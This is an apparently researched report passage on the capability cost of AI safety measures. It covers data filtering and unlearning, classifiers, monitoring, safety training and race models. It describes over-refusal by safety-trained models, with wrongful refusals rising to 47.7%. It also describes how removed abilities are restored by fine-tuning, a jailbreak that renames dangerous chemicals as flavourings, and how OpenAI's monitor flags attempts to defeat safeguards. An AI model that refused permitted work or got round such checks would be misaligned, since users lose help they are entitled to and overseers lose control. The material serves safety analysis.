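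Saving a model can also undo some of the unlearning, so tests run on the training version can mislead the developer. Released weights often have fewer digits than the weights used in training, and rounding can erase very small changes. In two unlearning runs, the saved copies showed a much smaller effect on Perl than the versions in training. The developer therefore has to test the copy it will release.

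Unlearning is the easiest of these methods to reverse because the model has already learned the ability. Pre-training creates many connections that support it, some of which also support other skills. Unlearning changes the weights just enough to stop these connections from producing good answers, so a small change in the other direction can make them work again. A model trained on filtered data never formed many of these connections, so fine-tuning has to teach it the subject as well as remove a block.

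How much harder it is to restore a filtered ability than an unlearned one depends on the filter. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford needed 1.5 times as many tokens to restore medical knowledge after document filtering as after RMU, an unlearning method, and 13 times as many when the filter blanked individual tokens. Unlearning looks slightly more resistant than document filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's table, but they applied it to models already trained on filtered documents.

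### Protein models and the effect of size

Some specialised models predict protein properties instead of words. They help biologists design medicines but could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and developers usually release the models' weights. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data and then trained such models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter also removed other organisms' proteins that are closely related to viral ones.

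One test measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. From the smallest size to the largest, unfiltered models improved by 0.196 on viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, while models trained without viral proteins improved by only 0.071. On other proteins, both groups improved by almost exactly the same amount. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on the missing proteins cost $47 to $79 and brought it back to the level of an unfiltered one, though it performed slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

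Filtering therefore did more damage to larger models, as it did in the token-filtering experiments. A larger model learns more about every subject in its training data, but filtering leaves it with less data on the removed subject.

The effect of model size on tamper resistance is less clear. In the protein study, a model with 3 billion parameters needed roughly 30 to 80 times as much computing power to recover as one with 150 million. In Glarou and Jaggi's study, the amount of text needed to undo suppression rose more than fivefold between the smallest and the largest model, but the amount needed to undo document filtering fell slightly. Undoing the filtering still took more computing power in the largest model, because larger models use more for each token.

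Rathi and Radford got a less encouraging result when they compared the attack with the original training. They found that larger models recover the removed ability with a smaller share of the computing power used in pre-training, and that resistance falls fastest for RMU. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models need a larger share of their pre-training text to recover it. The disagreement may come partly from the design of the experiments, because Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

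No one has published a comparable test on a model near the frontier. If the cost of recovering the ability kept rising as it did between 150 million and 3 billion parameters in the protein study, recovering it in a model with 3 trillion parameters would cost roughly $140,000 to $2 million. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a thousandfold from one kind of model. That sum would stop most individuals, but it is far below the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model.

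A filter also has more chances to miss text it should remove when the training set is larger. Rathi and Radford found that labelling errors greatly weaken filtering. A developer can compensate by discarding more doubtful text, but then loses more useful text too.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

By 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pre-training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filter worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described training data that excluded collections of attack programs and the source code of malicious software. Moonshot published a comparison of a very large model trained with and without the removed data, which is rarer.

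According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is a version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more training after pre-training. Most of the extra training was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) describes how Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at hacking as this training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final training, and in the practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed this material from both and kept the general coding tasks.

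It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%.

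The removal doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, lowering its score from 90.5% to 81%. But its predecessor scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, so the new model still gained 48 percentage points. Without the removal it would have gained 57.5, so the removal took away about a sixth of the gain.

Allowing three attempts makes the difference look smaller. If every attempt at every task had the same independent chance of success, the two versions would solve about 54% and 43% of the tasks on the first attempt. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough. An attacker can usually try again anyway.

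Moonshot's test also differs from the pre-training experiments because the company removed material only from the later training. K3.1 Pro could therefore keep whatever its predecessor, K3, had already learned about security, which was a considerable amount. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that in British and American government tests, K3 got on average to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Filtering the data from the beginning might have had a larger effect, but Moonshot would have had to repeat the pre-training.

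Moonshot did not report whether fine-tuning restores the lost ability. This matters more for K3.1 Pro than for a closed model, because the company released the weights in early November. An attacker would only need to recover the difference between two versions that are both good at hacking. Moonshot also did not publish how much material it removed or a matching comparison for ordinary coding, so outsiders cannot work out the safety tax.

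The benchmark is Moonshot's own. The company argued that the released model did not extend the frontier of hacking ability because it was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model separately and reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three simulated networks. AISI did not test a version with the security material, so its result shows how capable the released model is but not how much difference the removal made.

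### Abilities that come with other skills

Filtering may also have limited effect on a skill like hacking. A programmer who repairs software has to understand how it works, find mistakes and test what happens when something goes wrong, and an attacker does much the same. A model that becomes very good at repairing software may therefore become good at attacking it, even if its training data contains no examples of attacks.

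K3.1 Pro's 81% is consistent with this but does not prove it. General coding tasks may have taught the model most of what it needed, or it may have relied on security material from K3's pre-training. To tell these explanations apart, a developer would have to train a large model without security material from the start.

Filtering should work better when an ability depends on specific facts that a model cannot easily infer from other subjects. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model, the damage was mostly limited to those families, and knowledge of the remaining viruses did not make up for the missing data. But fine-tuning their largest filtered model on measurements of non-viral proteins closed 63% of the original gap in predicting the effects of viral mutations.

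A developer could respond by filtering more broadly, but making a model bad at hacking might require removing much of what makes it good at programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Biology offers a better chance of removing only the dangerous ability, although the token-filtering and suppression experiments both made models somewhat worse at subjects close to the one they targeted.

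### Knowledge supplied when the model is in use

A model can also use knowledge that is not in its weights, since users can paste documents into a request and many systems can search the internet. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models then did well, even though they had never learned the subject.

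Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models do badly on the questions even when the supplied text contained the answer. But no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and the supplied text together.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a document with the answer could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is convincing when the answer is a single fact in a clear summary, but less so when a capable agent can read hundreds of technical papers, compare their methods and explain them to someone without the necessary training. K3.1 Pro can take in up to a million tokens at once, enough for several books.

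For a closed model, the same weakness can be useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without sensitive knowledge and keep that knowledge in a separate database, which the model could consult only when working for trusted users. With this form of gated access, the developer would not have to train a second model for approved customers. But anyone who has the documents can supply them to an open-weight model.

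Fine-tuning and supplying documents both require access to the missing material. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest restricting access to the data needed to train models for dangerous tasks, or to the models themselves. For protein models, restricting the data would be difficult now because most of the data an attacker would need is already public.

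## How much capability a safety measure costs

Filtering a dangerous subject out of the training data only slightly reduces a model's capabilities outside that subject and closely related ones. Other safety measures use computing power, make the model refuse harmless requests, or delay its release. These effects are hard to compare with one another or with a lead over competitors, which is measured in time.

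In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, divided the safety tax into lost performance, development costs and delay. A system loses performance if it does worse at some task than it would without the safety measure. Development costs include researchers' time, computing power and payments to people who rate the model's answers. The delay is the time needed to make a pre-trained model safe enough to release.

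Leike guessed that turning the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months, but OpenAI could later do similar work in three because it already had much of the data and code. Most of the cost of developing InstructGPT did not depend on the model's size, so it should become a smaller share of the total as models get more expensive. Leike warned that the time savings might not last, because the same methods will stop working on sufficiently capable models.

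markovial, in *Alignment Tax*, a reference entry on the website Alignment Forum, describes two extremes. If there is no tax, a developer loses nothing by making its system safe. If the tax is at its maximum, a safe system has no useful abilities left, and the developer has to choose between an unsafe system and none at all. Most measures probably fall somewhere in between. The entry credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two responses. Developers and governments can be willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it by finding cheaper ways to make systems safe and by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are easiest to make safe.

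### Turning a slowdown into months

Leike suggested measuring lost performance by the extra computation the safer system needs, while in use, to do as well as the original. If it has to attempt every task twice and keep the better result, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts at a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, because three of the four attempts are extra. (Leike's own figure is 40%, which also counts the first attempt.)

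When computing power grows steadily, extra computation can be converted into time. Suppose the available computing power doubles every *T* months, and the safer system needs *k* times as much computation as the original. After *n* doublings there is 2^*n* times as much computing power. The safer system can do what the original does today once 2^*n* = *k*, which takes log₂(*k*) doublings. The delay in months is therefore

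*T* × log₂(*k*).

In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, doubling about every 5.4 months. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in the same period, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, doubling every 8.7 months. The table shows the delay at both rates.

| Computation the safer system needs | Delay if capacity doubles every 5.4 months | Delay if capacity doubles every 8.7 months |
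|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 2 days | 4 days |
| 20% more | 1.4 months | 2.3 months |
| Twice as much | 5.4 months | 8.7 months |
| 100 times as much | 36 months | 58 months |

At the faster rate, Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown would therefore mean a delay of about three years, and a 20% overhead would mean about six weeks. These figures are only illustrative, since they assume that growth continues at the same pace. Li expects growth to slow, in which case the same overhead would cause a longer delay.

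A single developer can also buy chips faster or more slowly than the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At those rates, Anthropic's spending grows by 20% in about 1.6 months and OpenAI's in about two. Because chips also improve, the two companies' computing power probably grows faster than their spending.

The formula fails for a skill that extra computation cannot replace. More attempts help a model write a program, because it can test each version and keep one that works. But a model that never learned about a family of viruses can't work out the missing measurements by thinking for longer, so no value of *k* makes up for the loss. No value of *k* helps with a request that the model always refuses, either.

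Speed can be another exception. Monitoring software can often run on separate chips at the same time as the model, so a developer can pay for it by buying more hardware. But if a safety method makes every step of a calculation take a hundred times as long, and each step depends on the one before, more chips may not speed up the answer.

### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that its new monitoring system uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors. Inference means running a model, either after training or during training so that it can practise tasks.

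The system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If an alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

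The 20% applies only to the computing that OpenAI monitors. If a company monitored half of its computing, the overhead would be 10% of the total. OpenAI found that the overhead varied substantially between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that, according to a spokesperson, the figure reflects internal research, so customers can't infer from it how much monitoring adds to the cost of the models they use.

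OpenAI's safety measures went beyond monitoring and delayed its research. After a security incident involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, the company stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then moved workloads one at a time into more isolated environments, and a significant number were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The formula for extra computation doesn't include these delays.

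### Two generations of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published more detailed figures for classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It calls them constitutional classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a written list of rules. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype safeguard against jailbreaks withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by 183 people, but refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power. A revised version reduced the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing power than running the model without it, and raised refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. That increase was about 19 conversations in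 a sample of 5,000 and was not statistically significant.

The classifiers had a weakness, however, because one checked only the user's request and the other checked only the answer. An attacker could, for example, have the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless without the request. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that checks the request and the answer together. It was harder to evade but took 50% more compute to run.

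Cunningham and colleagues then reduced the computation needed by running simpler checks first. The final version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on internal activity the model already produces. They estimated that for one public model with 27 billion parameters, a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends roughly 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system bases its decision on both scores.

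The table compares the four designs. A jailbreak counts as a serious weakness if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions in the test.

| Design | Computing cost relative to the 2025 design | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and answer (2025 design) | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
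| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 28% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The design with the lowest overhead was also the hardest to break. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, down from 23.7%. In the formula above, this reduces the delay from about seven weeks to two days. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If half went to running models for customers, the old overhead would have cost about $1.2 billion that quarter and the new one about $50 million.

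The improvement in refusals is less certain. Anthropic reported an 87% drop, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs with one another, the 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. By that measure the drop was about a third, and two of the designs that used more compute refused less often than the final one.

An average refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate for a few users. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. If half of these refusals fell on biologists who sent 0.5% of all requests, one in twenty of the biologists' requests would be refused. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe used in the final design flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did.

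### Safety training and reasoning

A reasoning model works through a problem in a chain of thought before it answers. Safety training can damage this skill. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained s1.1-32B, a public model with 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses. They tried two sets of examples, one with long chains of thought in the responses and one with a short, fixed thought followed by an immediate refusal. The table gives the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 new questions.

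| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With safety training on long chains of thought | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With safety training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on short refusals made the model safe but worse at reasoning than it had been before it learned to reason. The training took only ten minutes on eight chips, so a measure that needs little time and computing power can still greatly reduce performance. In another model, LIMO32B, training on long chains of thought lowered accuracy on the science test from 49.5% to 41.4% without reducing harmful answers at all.

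Later work suggests that much of this loss comes from the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) describes refusal training with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change. The models became about as safe as with ordinary fine-tuning and kept most of their reasoning ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other remedies, including better safety examples and freezing the weights that matter most for reasoning.

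Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, addressed the conflict directly. At each step of training they calculated two gradients, which give the directions for changing the weights. One, *g*ₛ, improves safety, and the other, *g*ᵣ, improves reasoning. If the two point partly in opposite directions, their product *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ is negative and the safety step harms reasoning. Sun and colleagues therefore replaced *g*ₛ with

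*g*ₛ − [min(0, *g*ₛ·*g*ᵣ) / ‖*g*ᵣ‖²] *g*ᵣ.

When the two directions are compatible, the minimum is zero and the formula leaves the safety step unchanged. When they conflict, it removes the part of that step that works against reasoning. The remaining step is at right angles to *g*ᵣ, so it would not affect reasoning if it were infinitely small. Real training steps are larger, so some reasoning ability may still be lost.

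In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while the average capability score, covering mathematics, programming and general knowledge, fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. In a model with 14 billion parameters, the safety average rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and the capability average from 73.4 to 73.8. Some individual capability scores changed more than the averages, and on one programming test the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

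Wrongful refusals rose much more, from 4.7% in the original model to 47.7% in the safety-trained model on harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Sun and colleagues reduced the rate to 22.3% by also training the model to answer such questions. The safety scores they report alongside the reasoning results match the version that refused 47.7%, so it is unclear how well the version that refused 22.3% reasons. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, because they rarely ask questions that resemble harmful ones.

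Sun and colleagues define the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance, or zero if there is no drop. By this definition, a model that refuses almost half of these harmless questions could have no safety tax, even though each refusal is a complete loss of performance for the person who needs an answer.

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that when safety training reduces successful attacks, it generally increases wrongful refusals. Sun and colleagues' model fits this pattern, as it was safer than the original model but refused more harmless questions. A model trained with an earlier method, STAR-1, was slightly less safe than theirs and refused even more of the harmless questions (35%). Better training can therefore make the trade-off less severe without removing it.

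### AI that only answers or predicts

Refusals and classifiers leave most of a system's abilities in place. A much broader limit would be to build "tool AI", which answers questions or makes predictions but never acts, instead of an agent. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which plans a route but leaves the driving to the user.

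The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tool AIs would lose to agent AIs. Part of his argument is economic. Someone who uses a tool has to read its suggestions, make a decision and carry it out, so a business that lets software act by itself will be faster and cheaper.

Gwern also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose which data to learn from, which calculations are worth the time and which experiment to try next, while a tool has to use what its designers give it. So even a customer who only wants good answers may do better with an agent.

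A tool's economic disadvantage compared with an agent grows as AI gets faster. Suppose an agent completes a job of 200 steps in an hour. With a tool, a person must check and carry out each step. If each step takes the person one minute, the job takes four hours and twenty minutes, about four times as long. If a later model needs only six minutes for its own part of the work, the job still takes almost three and a half hours with the tool, about 34 times as long as with the agent. More computing power doesn't shorten the 200 minutes the person needs.

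In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues argue that an AI system becomes dangerous when it combines intelligence with goals of its own and the means to act on them. They propose a non-agentic system called "Scientist AI", which would keep the intelligence but have no lasting goals and very limited means of acting.

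It would have two parts. A world model would propose theories that explain the available data, and an inference system would use these theories to answer questions. Instead of relying on the single best theory, the system would weigh each one by its probability:

P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but one gives a 90% chance that a chemical is toxic and the other gives 10%. The system would answer 50%, and scientists could look for an experiment that distinguishes the theories. Bengio and colleagues also want the system to treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that someone wrote it, rather than as something to imitate. They hope this would keep it from picking up human goals or habits of deception.

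They propose using the Scientist AI for research and as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Customers could then keep their agents. The safety tax would be the guardrail's computation and the harmless actions it blocked by mistake. If the guardrail needed as much computation as the agent, *k* would be 2 and the delay about 5.4 months.

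People could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action is most likely to achieve some goal and automatically carrying out the answer. Another major uncertainty is whether a system that does not act can predict as well as one that does. Bengio and colleagues describe a design and a research plan, so their paper cannot settle this.

The spread of agents in programming supports Gwern's economic argument. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued OpenAI researchers' use of these agents at the prices outside customers pay. That pace can't last, since a year of monthly doublings would be a 4,000-fold increase, and heavy use doesn't prove that the work is worth its price. But these researchers could ask a chatbot for advice and write the code themselves, and they are increasingly choosing agents instead.

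The supply of computing power is also growing. Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's most capable models. If companies find enough work for them, a developer that sells only tools would miss a very large market.

Evidence from science gives Bengio and colleagues more support. Epoch AI found that 17% of new biology papers acknowledged using language models, while a slightly larger share acknowledged using specialised AI tools such as AlphaFold. AlphaFold only predicts the shapes of proteins, but biologists find it useful because they need the predictions themselves. These figures don't show how many of the language models were used as agents.

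Anthropic's classifiers already perform a simple version of the guardrail's task. They estimate whether an exchange is harmful and can stop it, with an overhead of about 1%. But they only have to recognise text on a few dangerous subjects, while the Scientist AI would have to predict an action's effects in the outside world. OpenAI's monitoring of agents is closer to that task, and its overhead is roughly 20%.

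Preventing an AI from acting is therefore likely to sacrifice little capability when people want a prediction and a lot when they want a job done. Programming is one of those jobs, and AI developers use agents for it to speed up their own research. A developer that gave up agents would lose that help as well as sales.

### Safety that improves the product

Some people dispute that safety is mainly a burden, arguing that customers want reliable systems and that techniques developed for safety have made models more useful. InstructGPT is the best-known example. Leike reported that people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model needs less than a hundredth of the computation, so for these users the training more than made up for a reduction as large as Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown. Such a gain is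 sometimes called a negative tax.

InstructGPT's training taught the model both to follow instructions, which made it more useful, and to avoid harmful answers, which may have made it less useful to some people. Leike noted that the comparison did not account for content restrictions, which could themselves make a model less useful. A fairer test of the restrictions would compare two models trained equally well to follow instructions, only one of which also refuses dangerous requests.

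The case for a negative tax is strongest for alignment training, which is not a capability limit. An agent that stays within its instructions and reports its mistakes is both safer and more useful. Anthropic also had Claude train models to do better on public tests of ten kinds of alignment failure, and for all ten Claude found fixes that did not reduce the models' capabilities.

Companies may pay for this kind of safety without outside pressure, because failures cost them money. In the economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), each firm looks for the balance of safety and usefulness that minimises its own costs, and collecting more safety data helps the firm find it. But a firm that considers only its own costs has little reason to pay for protecting people who aren't its customers and can't sue it.

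Capability limits take the least away from legitimate users when few of them need the blocked ability. Hardly any customers need instructions for making nerve gas, so a precise classifier on that subject barely affects them. Limits on hacking block more legitimate work, as with Astra, because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers.

Limits on autonomy can make a system more or less useful to customers. Many users would be glad if an agent asked before deleting their files, but an agent that asks before every step has almost no more autonomy than a tool. Slowing a system down doesn't benefit customers, since nobody prefers to wait longer for the same answer.

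Customers may also choose a product with fewer restrictions. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards and became more widely used. Leike considered this a possible effect of the safety tax, but noted that the products also differed in other ways.

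## When a developer can afford the cost: models of AI races

Bostrom's second premise was that a developer in a close race may lose its lead if it alone accepts a handicap. Researchers have studied this premise with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others do. They describe a race with a few numbers, such as the size of the lead and the value of winning, and then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer would do better by changing only its own choice.

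### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and widely cited model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

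Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Complete safety therefore costs one unit of capability. Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team is ahead of the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, so its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as

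*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

In equilibrium, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is at least as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.3, it chooses complete safety. If a rival considers losing as bad as a disaster, the leader chooses complete safety only when its lead is at least as large as the capability it would give up. A rival that minds losing less won't take such large risks to overtake, so a smaller lead is enough.

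Armstrong and his colleagues also considered teams that know only their own capability and teams that don't know any team's capability, even their own. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2. If they know neither capability, both choose complete safety, because cutting it would improve their chances of winning too little to justify the danger. If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The stronger team wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is about 33%. If both capabilities are public, the risk is 42%.

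The table gives the risk of disaster in this case and four others, calculated from the paper's formulas. Halving the cost of safety has the same effect as doubling *µ*.

| Case | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
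| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, safety half as costly | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Knowing more about capabilities increases the risk because teams can better judge when cutting safety would help them win. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, and a weak team seldom wins. If all capabilities are public, even a very strong team takes risks when another is close behind. Adding teams usually increases the risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and differences in capability are large compared with how far safety precautions set a team back. In that case, having more teams makes a weak winner less likely.

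The last row of the table supports the search for safeguards that reduce capability less, such as Anthropic's newer classifiers. When developers know each other's capabilities, halving the capability lost for a given level of safety lowers the risk about as much as halving the enmity between developers, and a developer can work on reducing that loss without its rivals' help.

### Holding back while a rival races

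*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries competing to build superintelligence, each of which can either race or pause. The same arithmetic works for companies. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. A country that pauses removes this danger but gives up 0.15 units of capability. It can still win, so a pause in this model works like a handicap.

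Chance also affects who wins. The front-runner has a lead of Δ, and *σ* measures how uncertain the technology is. If *p* is the front-runner's probability of winning when it holds back and its rival races, then

ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] = (Δ − (1 − *s*))/*σ*.

The left side, called the log-odds, is zero when the chance is 50% and positive when the chance is higher. Here *s*, the chance that a racing country's AI stays under control, is 0.85, so the danger of racing and the handicap of holding back are both 1 − *s*, or 0.15. The front-runner has a better than even chance only if its lead exceeds 0.15, whatever the value of *σ*. The table gives its chances when *σ* is 0.1.

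| Front-runner's lead | Chance of winning if both race | Chance of winning if it holds back alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.15 | 82% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 95% | 82% |

When the technology is less certain, the lead and the handicap both matter less. If *σ* is 0.2, a front-runner with a lead of 0.1 that holds back wins 44% of the time instead of 38%.

The condition that the lead must exceed the handicap can also be stated in months. If computing capacity for AI agents keeps growing at its recent rate, a developer with a three-month lead could accept a 20% overhead, like that of OpenAI's monitoring, and stay ahead. Bostrom's hundredfold slowdown would set it back by twelve times its lead.

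### Fear of disaster against fear of losing

A developer may not decide whether to hold back by asking if it would still have a better than even chance of winning. At a lead of 0.15, holding back lowers its chance from 82% to 50%, and it may be unwilling to give up that much. It may also accept much worse odds if it fears its own system enough.

Roussel and colleagues value a safe win at 1 and a loss of control at −*C*. The value of safely losing is 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If *P* is the front-runner's chance of winning when both race, it does better to hold back against a racing rival when

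*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^((1−*s*)/*σ*) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

Suppose the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and *σ* is 0.1. With no lead, a country should hold back if losing control would be at least 8.9 times as bad as a safe win would be good. With a lead of 0.1, the threshold falls to 4.3. With a lead of 0.3, the country should hold back even if *C* is zero. Holding back lowers its chance of winning from 95% to 82% but guarantees that a win is safe, whereas racing would give it a safe win only 81% of the time.

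A developer therefore doesn't need a lead if it fears disaster enough. It is hard to establish whether anyone fears it that much. Roussel and colleagues cite expert statements and opinion polls as signs that concern is growing, but these don't show whether a government or company considers losing control twice or nine times as bad as winning is good.

The outcome also depends on the weaker player. With a lead of 0.3, the leader holds back in every case, but its rival does the same only if *C* is at least 3.9. Below that, the rival races in the hope of overtaking. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". Bostrom had the same situation in mind, with a careful leader accepting the handicap alone and relying on its lead.

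Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In its model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe hurts both players equally, whoever causes it. In a simplified version, winning is worth *G*, and whoever deploys first causes a catastrophe with probability *q*, which does harm *D* to each player. A player expects *G* − *qD* from deploying first and −*qD* from waiting while its rival deploys. The difference is *G*, however large *D* is, so fear of catastrophe gives neither player a reason to wait.

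Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger catastrophe widens this region because it makes deployment worse for the players without making waiting more attractive. He also expects smaller disasters to fail as warnings, since they leave the prize for winning unchanged. He proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and making the winner share the prize.

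The two models differ on what a player achieves by holding back. Tan assumes that the danger is the same if the rival goes first. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a player that holds back can still win, and the world is then safe. The player weights the harm from a catastrophe by (1 − *s*) × *p*, where *p* is again its chance of winning while it holds back. If *p* is close to zero, the catastrophe stops affecting the decision, as Tan found. At *σ* = 0.1, a lead of 0.3 gives the catastrophe 4.5 times as much weight as no lead does. A lead therefore reduces what a player gives up by holding back and also makes holding back more likely to prevent the catastrophe.

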